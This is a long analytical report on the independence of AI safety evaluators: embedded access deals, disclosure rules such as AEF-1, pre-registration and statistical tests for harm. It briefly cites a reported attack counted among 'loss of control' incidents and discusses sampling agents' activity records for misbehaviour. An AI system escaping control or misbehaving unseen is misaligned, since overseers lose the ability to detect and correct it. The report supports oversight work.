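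### What evaluators asked for

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), before Anthropic or OpenAI announced its terms. The letter sets out five conditions, which the table compares with the two companies' reported terms.

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
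| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Apollo writes its own conclusions, but needs OpenAI's attestation for some information |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | METR has employee-like access, while others have less | Four evaluators, each with a separate project |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms | METR can challenge redactions publicly | Apollo can describe the limits on its work; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
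| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | None reported | None reported |
| Access like that of senior staff who assess risks | Roughly equivalent, with exceptions | Varies by project and falls short |

The first condition also excludes evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's tools might therefore disqualify its subsidiary Faculty, depending on how large a deal must be to count as significant.

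The fourth condition matters most to an evaluator that expects to publish unfavorable results. The signatories want funding that continues after an unflattering report and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. They don't ask for guaranteed future access, although a developer can withdraw access without going to court. A fixed access term of several years, during which the developer could remove an evaluator only for breaking security rules, would provide that guarantee.

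Several signatories work for organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, that could be hired as embedded evaluators. They have an interest in secure funding and wide access, but they also know from experience where negotiations with developers go wrong.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners placed by regulators inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners need to be on site to notice dangers in time. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

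The biggest difference is legal authority. Under American law, federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules require power plants to give its resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. METR has a similar kind of access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. METR also can't order Anthropic to change anything, whereas the commission can shut down a reactor.

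Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors draw government salaries, but the companies they inspect supply much of the money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges fees to the national banks it supervises, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Industry money does less harm here because a bank can't stop paying its regulator after a bad inspection, a protection that AI evaluators lack.

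Regulators also rotate inspectors to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency generally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant. A senior bank examiner who leaves must usually wait a year before working for the bank. No such rule covers all of AI evaluation. Strict rotation would be hard with so few evaluators, but it would be easier to require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a company she assessed.

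METR is freer to publish its findings than a bank examiner, whose reports are confidential. Publicity also matters more to an evaluator like METR, which can't order a company to change its conduct as a bank regulator can, and has few other ways to influence it.

The number of reviewers also matters. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects the six people from METR to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

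Random sampling would help with the volume. If the six examined 300 randomly chosen records of agents' activity and found no serious misbehaviour, they could be 95% confident that it occurred in no more than about 1% of records. But 1% of a million records is 10,000, so sampling is poor at ruling out rare disasters. It also fails if the developer chooses the records or keeps some out of the sample.

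### Publication as a check, and what the law adds

These weaknesses support the view that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic. METR works there with Anthropic's permission, sees only what Anthropic allows and can't stop a launch. That view is correct if a check means the power to prevent something.

But publication can lead people who do have power to use it. A month after the report on the Hugging Face attack, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on it to the US Senate. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The report may not have caused either event, since the attack was already public. Still, lawmakers and courts can use an outsider's account, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an evaluator never saw. Publication works badly when the evidence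 is secret or the harm comes before the report.

The EU's AI Act gives some outside evaluators the legal backing that METR lacks. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint experts, who must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

Routine testing depends more on a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act. Developers that sign it promise to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm), but they still choose who tests a model before release. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. They also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing a model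 or publishing findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules.

The US state of Illinois has passed a law requiring AI developers to undergo audits from 2028. A legal duty to be audited prevents a developer from refusing every evaluator, but it does less to protect the auditor's independence if the developer can choose the auditor, pay its fees and replace it after a bad report.

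## Declaring conflicts: what a disclosure must contain and what it achieves

An auditor whom a developer chooses, pays and can replace can still disclose this arrangement to readers. Disclosure only helps readers decide how far to trust a result; it does not remove the payments, shares or friendships that create the conflict. Its value therefore depends on what it contains and how readers use it.

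### The parts of a declaration

Take the nonprofit institute that tested whether a forthcoming model hides its mistakes, with the developer paying half the cost. A full declaration would state that the developer paid $150,000, supplied the model five weeks before launch, read the draft and asked for four changes, two of which the authors accepted. It would add that one author left the developer last year, still holds shares worth over $100,000, and wrote the test prompts but didn't score the transcripts. Readers could then look harder at the prompts and worry less about the scoring. A declaration that "some authors have ties to industry" would also be true, but it would be nearly useless to them.

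A disclosure rule must specify whose interests count, which kinds, how far back they go, whether small sums matter and what happens after a declaration. The most widely used disclosure form in medicine is that of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Each author fills in 13 items. The first covers all support for the work, including free materials and help with the writing, with no time limit. The others cover the past 36 months and include grants, consulting and lecture fees, travel, shares, gifts and unpaid posts in advocacy groups. The last item covers any other financial or non-financial interest. There is no minimum sum, and under the form's instructions authors should declare an interest when in doubt.

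The ICMJE form also treats an author's tie to another party as relevant if the article could affect that party's interests, even if that party is a nonprofit or did not fund the research. An author testing an OpenAI model would therefore have to declare consulting fees from Anthropic, since a bad result for OpenAI may help Anthropic.

Disclosure requirements came late to machine learning. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began to require funding disclosures in 2020, just after the period in which Hagendorff and Meding found hardly any conflict-of-interest statements. Authors must declare the funding behind the paper and any related financial ties over the past 36 months. They add the statement only to the final paper because it would reveal their identities to reviewers, who therefore decide whether to accept the paper without knowing who funded it.

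NeurIPS does more about its reviewers' conflicts. It asks them to list their recent employers and collaborators, and doesn't assign them papers by those collaborators or by people at those employers. This limits favoritism, but it doesn't address a company's influence on what authors write.

Both sets of rules are for academic papers, but most evaluators publish their own reports, with no journal editor to require a disclosure form. The AI Evaluator Forum, the association of twelve evaluators behind September's open letter, wrote a standard for them called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The evaluators who wrote the standard are therefore among those who have to follow it, as in most self-regulating professions.

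AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose relevant conflicts alongside each evaluation and complete a checklist. It also bars the "system provider", the developer of the model under test, from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

| | ICMJE form | NeurIPS | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Each author separately | The authors, in the paper | The evaluator, for itself and its staff |
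| How far back | No limit for support of the work itself, 36 months for other ties | 36 months | The checklist asks only about jobs held during the evaluation |
| What follows | The editor decides what to do and publishes the declaration | The declaration appears in the final paper | The declaration appears with the results, and control by the developer disqualifies the evaluator |

Some rules set a minimum value to exclude trivial interests, such as a conference lunch. For research it funds, the US Public Health Service sets the threshold at $5,000 in payments and shares over a year, including those of the researcher's spouse and dependent children. Any shareholding counts if the company's shares don't trade publicly. But a statement that an interest exceeds $5,000 could mean $6,000 or $6 million. Because AI developers' shares are worth so much, a declaration needs to give at least a rough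 range.

After someone declares a conflict, an organisation may also limit their role. Medical guideline panels of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a member with a relevant tie discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Transluce bars staff from evaluating a developer's models if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. The policy doesn't define "significant", so outsiders can't tell whether $20,000 in shares would keep someone off a project. For lesser conflicts, Transluce can have someone else scrutinise the person's work.

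A declaration also has to reach readers in time and appear beside the finding it concerns. Epoch AI, for instance, disclosed late that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath test.

### Five charges against AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his first article on the Forum's members, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, but it did not reassure him. In December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained that the standard runs to about 19 pages, compared with about one for the ICMJE's policy, yet ignores the existing literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are self-citations.

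The page count is a weak objection, since AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation as a whole and the ICMJE's policy covers only conflicts. But people in medicine have spent decades learning what gets left off disclosure forms, and the criticisms below concern gaps that medical rules had mostly addressed.

AEF-1's checklist includes the question of whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left OpenAI last month, or finished a consulting contract there last week, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

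Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o report. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The AEF-1 checklist attached to that report does not list his recent job at OpenAI.

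Hewitt's website mentions the consulting, and Cunningham had written publicly about his move, so neither man hid anything. But a reader of the two reports would have had to know whom to look up. Cunningham's case also shows that a job title is not enough to judge a conflict. Former employees may keep shares that make them lenient, or leave with a grievance that makes them harsh. Cunningham had accused OpenAI of turning his team towards advocacy. A useful declaration would give the dates of his job and state whether he still had a financial interest in the company.

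The second charge is that a competitor could control an evaluator. AEF-1 rules out control only by the developer whose system is being tested. It doesn't expressly forbid OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, though the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake OpenAI held.

Goodfire, which OpenAI chose in November for one of its embedded assessments, comes closest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control, and an investment in a funding round usually buys only a small share. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so confidential information reaching a rival is a bigger worry than a slanted public report.

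The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further than its AEF-1 standard. Its letter of September 2026 states that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers competitors as well as the company under assessment. Adding that clause to AEF-1 would extend the restriction to every evaluator. It would still allow minority stakes like Anthropic's, which readers would learn about only through disclosure.

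The third problem is shares held by relatives. AEF-1 covers those held directly by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up as an evaluator of it. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this conflict.

The Public Health Service's rules also cover no relatives beyond spouses and dependent children, so AEF-1 is not unusually lax here. Every list of relatives leaves somebody out, and a longer one would require evaluators to ask relatives as distant as cousins about their investments. It would be better to ask evaluators whether, as far as they know, anyone close to them stands to gain or lose substantially from the result. That question would cover the sister, as well as friends and former housemates, who matter more than cousins do in a small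 field.

The fourth charge, that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of future access, is true of any disclosure rule, because disclosure can only describe the access. METR's *Featured Research* page does this in part, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free tokens. It would also help to know when the present access ends, who decides on renewal, and whether the parties were negotiating a new agreement while the evaluators were writing.

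Donors may also own part of an AI company without the evaluator's readers knowing. An evaluator often can't see its donors' investments, but it can ask. It could require anyone who gives more than 5% of its income to state whether they hold shares in a developer, and publish the answers by size of stake. If a donor refused to answer, the evaluator could disclose the refusal. The revenue percentages Transluce publishes are a step in this direction, but they leave out foundations that own shares in a developer.

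Most of these criticisms are fair to the checklist but less fair to the standard as a whole, because AEF-1 also contains a general requirement that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A natural reading of that requirement would cover a job offer, a sister's shares and a donor's stake. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question would catch them. But the general requirement depends on the evaluator noticing a conflict and admitting that it matters, so specific questions are useful for prompting people who would rather not think about it.

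California may soon have more influence than the Forum over what a disclosure must contain. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A public registry would be a convenient place for standing declarations of funding, shareholdings and recent jobs, so each report would need to add only the details specific to it.

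### An evaluator in talks about a job

METR's November assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research shows the difference between the two kinds of question. During the assessment, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, but it described the talks in the assessment's disclosures, where Bak-Coleman learned of them.

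A prospective job can matter more than a past one. Suppose an evaluator earns $250,000 a year and hopes for a post at the developer that pays $1 million in salary and shares. If an unwelcome report would lower her chance of getting it from 50% to 40%, it would cost her an expected $75,000 in the first year. That is 15 times the sum at which the Public Health Service's rules begin to apply, even though the developer has paid her nothing. In Anthropic's case, a job would also have come with the prospect of shares in a company about to go public.

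The ICMJE form has no line for job offers either, though it does ask about patents that an author is still planning. A conscientious author would put job talks under the form's last item. US law bars a federal employee from working on a matter that affects the financial interests of a company with which she is negotiating for a job, unless she gets a waiver. An evaluator could adopt the same rule for its staff, but an organisation of METR's size might then have to take someone off an assessment halfway through, when few others have access to the evidence. It could instead ask staff to postpone any job talks until the report is out.

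METR counts something as a conflict if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. The job talks surely warranted disclosure by that standard. Whether they also warranted recusal depends on details such as when the talks began, who started them, and whether the evaluator was drafting the conclusions or checking a spreadsheet.

A practical weakness of the test is that METR has to imagine the outsider, and people who know and like a colleague will tend to imagine a forgiving one. METR could instead survey real outsiders, giving 100 people the assessment with the disclosure and another 100 the same text without it, and comparing how much each group trusted the findings. This may not be worth the effort for a single report, but one survey could guide years of decisions about similar conflicts.

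METR's published conclusions offer some reassurance. On the same day, it issued its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic would have left out the second conclusion. Its inclusion doesn't show what influence the person in talks had on either document, since METR wrote both as an organisation.

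In the assessment, METR could also state whether its findings depended on material that Anthropic had redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. No conflict-of-interest form requires this kind of disclosure, but it is more useful than a note that the developer had reviewed the draft, because readers can tell which conclusions rest on evidence they will never see. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1 and adds practices of its own, also promises to state whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. It does not let developers redact results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

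### Philosophers and a UN panel

In 2026 a group of philosophers published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure from authors with ties to AI companies. More than 150 people had signed it by the time *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* appeared in reply. In the letter, the philosophers warn of "problematic influence from commercial interests" and cite the history of industries that shaped research to protect themselves. Under their proposal, authors would declare financial ties and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies, and would also make disclosures for work they have already published. The letter also raises the possibility of retraction when an author has failed to disclose.

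*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues persuasively that philosophy needs such rules too, because readers can check an argument but not the choices behind it. A scientist can drop inconvenient data without anyone noticing, whereas a philosopher's argument is all on the page and is sound or unsound whoever paid for it. But a philosopher with a grant from a developer may spend ten pages on a weak objection and two sentences on a strong one, or never raise an awkward question at all.

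The essay's author is enthusiastic about AI, takes no money from the industry, and supports the central request. He calls the conflicts real but not "significant", because most philosophical writing on AI is critical anyway. That reason applies to the literature as a whole, but disclosure is for someone reading one article. If a philosopher argues that relying on a chatbot does no harm to a student's mind, the reader needs to know that the chatbot's maker paid for the argument, however many papers argue the opposite.

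He objects to three details. He thinks the rule on personal relationships is too wide, retroactive disclosures are unfair to authors who followed the norms of their day, and correction is usually a better remedy than retraction. He is right about retraction, because it suits findings that nobody should rely on, and an undisclosed grant doesn't make an argument invalid. Retroactive disclosure seems less burdensome than he suggests, since an author could add a sentence to an old article without anyone accusing her of breaking a rule.

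Deciding which personal relationships to disclose is harder. Evaluators test particular companies' models, so a close friend at one of those companies may matter a good deal. A philosopher's work on whether machines could be conscious is much less closely tied to any company's fortunes, so journals might reasonably ask only about partners and close family there.

The essay also argues that disclosure should be applied consistently. Its main example is the Mellon Foundation, a dominant funder of the humanities. In 2020 Mellon decided to favour social justice in all its grants, and academics have accused it of steering their research. The letter itself acknowledges that all externally funded work should carry disclosures. By the same reasoning, a philosopher who takes a grant from a foundation worried about AI catastrophe should declare it when she writes that catastrophe is likely. The essay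 ends by declaring its own grant, which is connected with the John Templeton Foundation.

He also worries that colleagues will use the disclosures as a list of people to shun. He argues that if the letter's signatories believe AI companies resemble tobacco companies, they have no reason to stop at transparency. The letter doesn't ask for shunning, so he is predicting what some of its supporters might do later. Still, a declaration can lead people to dismiss good work as well as bad.

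In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body that advises governments and has 40 members serving in a personal capacity. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same country or the same institution. The limit on institutions prevents any one company or university from filling the panel, but it would not stop a dozen members at different institutions from having taken money from the same company. Only their declarations could reveal that, and the public benefits only if the UN publishes them.

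Jefferson Public Radio reports that the panel's head also signed September's letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. A government reading the panel's advice on evaluators would want to know that the panel's head had already backed one group's proposals, even though a signature isn't a financial interest and someone who knows the subject will have opinions on it. In this case, the letter makes that support public.

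### What people do with a disclosure

An experiment suggests that disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for more accurate guesses. Each guesser received advice from another participant, who had examined the jar closely and knew the range its value fell within.

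Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high and so had a reason to exaggerate. Half of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict learned about it. These are the approximate averages across the jars.

| Advisers' incentive | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
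| A high guess, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

The conflict alone raised the advice by $3.70, and disclosing it added another $4. Guessers who knew about the conflict went $6.10 below the advice, compared with $3.40 for those who didn't know. This extra discount of $2.70 was smaller than the extra $4 of exaggeration, so the guesses of people who had been warned ended up higher than those of people who hadn't. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off.

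Cain and his colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that exaggerating is fairer because the listener has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, and they learn from a disclosure that the advice is biased but not by how much.

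Even a perfectly rational reader would face this last difficulty. Suppose she thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and an evaluator then passes it, meaning the evaluator reports that it is safe. If evaluators pass 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, she should now be 82% confident that the model is safe (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2)). If a conflict of interest leads the evaluator to pass 40% of unsafe models, her confidence should be 69%, and if the evaluator passes 60% of them, it should be 60%. She can infer from a declared conflict that 82% is probably too high, but not which of the other figures to use.

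A declared conflict can also make an unfavourable report more convincing. If an evaluator inclined to pass models fails one anyway, the reader has more reason to believe the result than if a neutral evaluator had failed it. A reader who knew about the job talks would therefore, if anything, give more weight to METR's view that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold.

Later experiments do not all match the coin-jar results. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure made little difference to how often advisers deceived people or how often listeners ignored the advice. Advisers did not think deception more acceptable after a disclosure, which counts against moral licensing as a general rule. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted a conflicted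 adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when somebody other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.

That pressure hardly applies to a stranger reading a report at home, but it might apply to a regulator who meets the same few evaluators every month. Unlike evaluators, the coin-jar advisers also had no reputation to protect, since the guessers couldn't check their record or refuse to hire them again. Exaggerating would harm METR's reputation, though only if somebody could eventually find out.

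Studies of professional readers are more relevant to AI research, but their results conflict. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 responded. The summaries differed in the trial's rigor and in its listed funder: a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or none. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with government funding. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as poor ones. If readers of AI research do the same, they will give too little credit to careful evaluators that take developers' money.

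Disclosure seems not to change how journal reviewers rate papers. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John et al., 2019) reports a trial with 1,480 manuscripts at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Some reviewers saw the authors' ICMJE disclosures and others did not. The average rating was 2.74 out of 5 with the disclosures and 2.70 without. Many of those authors had nothing to declare, which would dilute any effect, but the result gives little reason to think that NeurIPS papers would be rated differently if reviewers could see who funded them.

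A disclosure requirement may do more good before a conflict arises. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers couldn't refuse the incentive to exaggerate. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept such a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, preferring to have nothing to report. For the requirement to deter an evaluator who is considering a job at Anthropic, she has to know before the first conversation that her employer will print it next to her findings. AEF-1's checklist covers only jobs that people already have, so it gives her no such warning.

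## Pre-registration and falsification conditions

Disclosure lets readers know that an author had a reason to prefer one result, but she can still try several analyses and report the one that gives it. Researchers can give up much of this freedom by publishing their plan before they see the data.

### What goes into the plan

Researchers file a pre-registration in an archive that records the filing date, such as AsPredicted or the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. If an institute wanted to test whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier, its plan would state the hypothesis (four weeks of daily use increases loneliness), the outcome measure (a named questionnaire on day 28), how many people will take part and whose answers the researchers will discard. It would also specify the statistical analysis and a stopping rule, which sets when data collection ends.

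The stopping rule affects the chance of a false positive, which rises from 5% to about 14% if researchers check the results after each fifth of the data arrives and stop as soon as they see a significant difference.

Few studies go exactly to plan. Researchers may change the plan when something unexpected happens, but they should report each deviation, its date and whether they had already seen any results.

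In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the study before the results exist. Reviewers can therefore criticise the design while the researchers can still improve it, and the journal can't later reject the paper for having dull or unwelcome findings. An early editorial, *Registered Reports*, calls the format a partial solution to a scientific culture that gives researchers few incentives to repeat studies or report negative results.

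Pre-registration mainly guards against false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of a product that does nothing will show an effect 5% of the time. If researchers run k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for 20. A company that tested a useless tutoring chatbot for 20 possible benefits would probably get at least one false positive that it could advertise. Naming one main outcome in advance brings the chance back to 5%.

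### When the sponsor hopes to find nothing

A developer accused of causing harm wants the opposite result, and it can usually get one honestly by paying for a small study.

Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If the standard deviation of loneliness scores is 10 points, a harm of 0.2 standard deviations is 2 points. In a trial with 50 chatbot users and 50 non-users, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by 0.2 standard deviations (√(2/50)), as much as the harm. A two-sided test at the 5% threshold would detect the harm only about 17% of the time, a probability called the test's power. The other 83% of the time, the institute could truthfully report "no significant difference" while fully complying with its pre-registration.

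Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which in this case takes about 392 people per group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

A two-point shift can matter across a large population. If 10% of people score above the level that counts as severe loneliness, and scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise that share to 14%, or 400,000 more people among 10 million users.

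The standard protection against false positives makes this problem worse. Researchers who test 20 outcomes often divide the 5% significance threshold by 20, to 0.25% for each test. With 50 people per group, this reduces the chance of detecting the same harm on any one outcome from 17% to about 2%, so a sponsor could appear rigorous by insisting on a correction that makes harm harder to detect.

Medical researchers have long had trouble with inconclusive results. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* examined 92 heart trials with non-significant results. The data were still compatible with a treatment that cut the risk by a quarter or more in 71% of the smaller trials and 28% of the larger ones. These trials tested for benefits, but a small trial can miss a harm in the same way.

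An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is no difference. The researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and test whether the data rule out a difference that large. When only harm matters, they need to rule out a difference in only one direction, and medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. They can calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, and claim "no meaningful harm" only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

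Suppose the margin is 0.2 standard deviations and the two groups finish with identical average scores. With 50 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to 0.39, so the institute can't claim that the chatbot is harmless. With 392 per group, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.14, so it can make that claim. This gives a sponsor that wants a finding of no harm a reason to pay for a large study.

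The sponsor also has a reason to argue for a wide margin. If the margin were 0.5, a chatbot with a true harm of 0.3 would pass a study with 392 people per group about 80% of the time. Someone without a stake in the result should therefore set the margin before the study starts.

Careless work can also help the sponsor in an equivalence test. If half of the comparison group secretly uses the chatbot, the two groups will look more alike. The plan therefore needs to define who counts as having followed the instructions and how much noncompliance would void the result.

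Equivalence and non-inferiority tests remain rare even where they would be useful. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* reviewed 35 fertility trials from leading medical journals. The main result was not significant in 25 of them, but researchers had designed only two of the 35 to test equivalence or non-inferiority.

### A sample falsification condition

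Before recruiting participants, an institute testing its sponsor's chatbot could publish the following commitment, which assumes that loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Element | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Four weeks of daily use raises adults' loneliness by less than 2 points on average. |
| Measure | The UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, on day 28. |
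| Sample | 980 adults. A random half use the chatbot for 20 minutes a day, and the others use no chatbot. If a fifth of each group drop out, 392 remain. |
| Margin | 2 points. The institute keeps the claim only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is below this. |
| Results that count against the claim | If the interval reaches 2 points, the institute withdraws the claim. If the whole interval is above zero, it reports that the chatbot makes people lonelier, even if the claim survives. |
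| Results that void the test | More than a fifth of either group drop out, more than 5% of the comparison group use a chatbot, or the sponsor changes the model. The institute then makes no claim of safety. |
| Deadline | The last questionnaire by April 30, 2027, and the report by July 31. |
| Judges | Two statisticians with no ties to the sponsor or its competitors. They settle all questions about doubtful data before they learn who used the chatbot. |
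| Publication | The institute publishes the report by July 31 whatever the result. The sponsor has 14 days to request the removal of confidential information and can't delay publication. |

Suppose 392 people remain in each group and the chatbot users score 0.5 points higher on average. The interval runs from −0.9 to 1.9, so the institute can keep its claim. If they score 0.8 points higher, the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.2, and the institute has to withdraw the claim. An ordinary test would have produced "no significant harm" in both cases.

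The sponsor could fairly object that a harmless chatbot would fail this test 20% of the time. The sponsor could reduce that to 5% by paying for about 650 people per group.

Some sponsors will refuse to sign such a commitment. An institute could publish its standard terms, so readers would notice if a report for a particular client lacked them.

### Whether registration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, and none of the earlier ones.

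The trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that registration was responsible for the lower success rate. In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have looked successful, which is close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked for other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had barely changed. Industry money couldn't easily explain a fall in favourable results either, since 23 of the 25 later trials received company funding or free drugs. But approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer good drugs to test. Some of the later trials had begun in the early 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so investigators must have registered them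 partway through. Comparing two periods can't separate the effects of all these changes.

Psychology shows a similar gap between ordinary papers and registered reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

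Both comparisons found fewer positive results with registration. A drug company testing for a benefit wants positive results, but an AI developer testing for harm would welcome fewer of them. The figures are therefore good evidence that registration limits exaggerated benefits, but not that it prevents researchers from missing harms.

The only one of the 30 earlier heart trials to find harm tested drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and it overturned the research Holman and Bruner describe. Its investigators had not registered it in advance, but they had chosen cardiac death or arrest as the main outcome. Registering a trial that measured only heartbeats would have preserved the mistake.

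### Facebook and the 2020 election

Before the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, invited outside academics to study how its platforms affected politics, and seventeen took part. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the academics agreed with the company to study four topics: polarisation, participation, knowledge and trust in democratic institutions. They then pre-registered more than a dozen studies.

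In the experiments, the team changed what some users saw and compared them with users whose feeds stayed the same. One experiment replaced Meta's algorithmically ranked feed with a chronological one, and another removed posts that friends had reshared. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, reports an experiment that removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election.

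Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers' conclusions. An independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, followed the work throughout and could comment on it publicly. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

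The team published the first papers in July 2023. The changes to the feeds had not reduced polarisation, and people who saw no reshared posts knew less about politics. Removing advertisements also had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't think the project should be a model for others. He called the project "independence by permission", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. The academics could therefore pre-register any analysis they liked, but only of data Meta was willing to provide.

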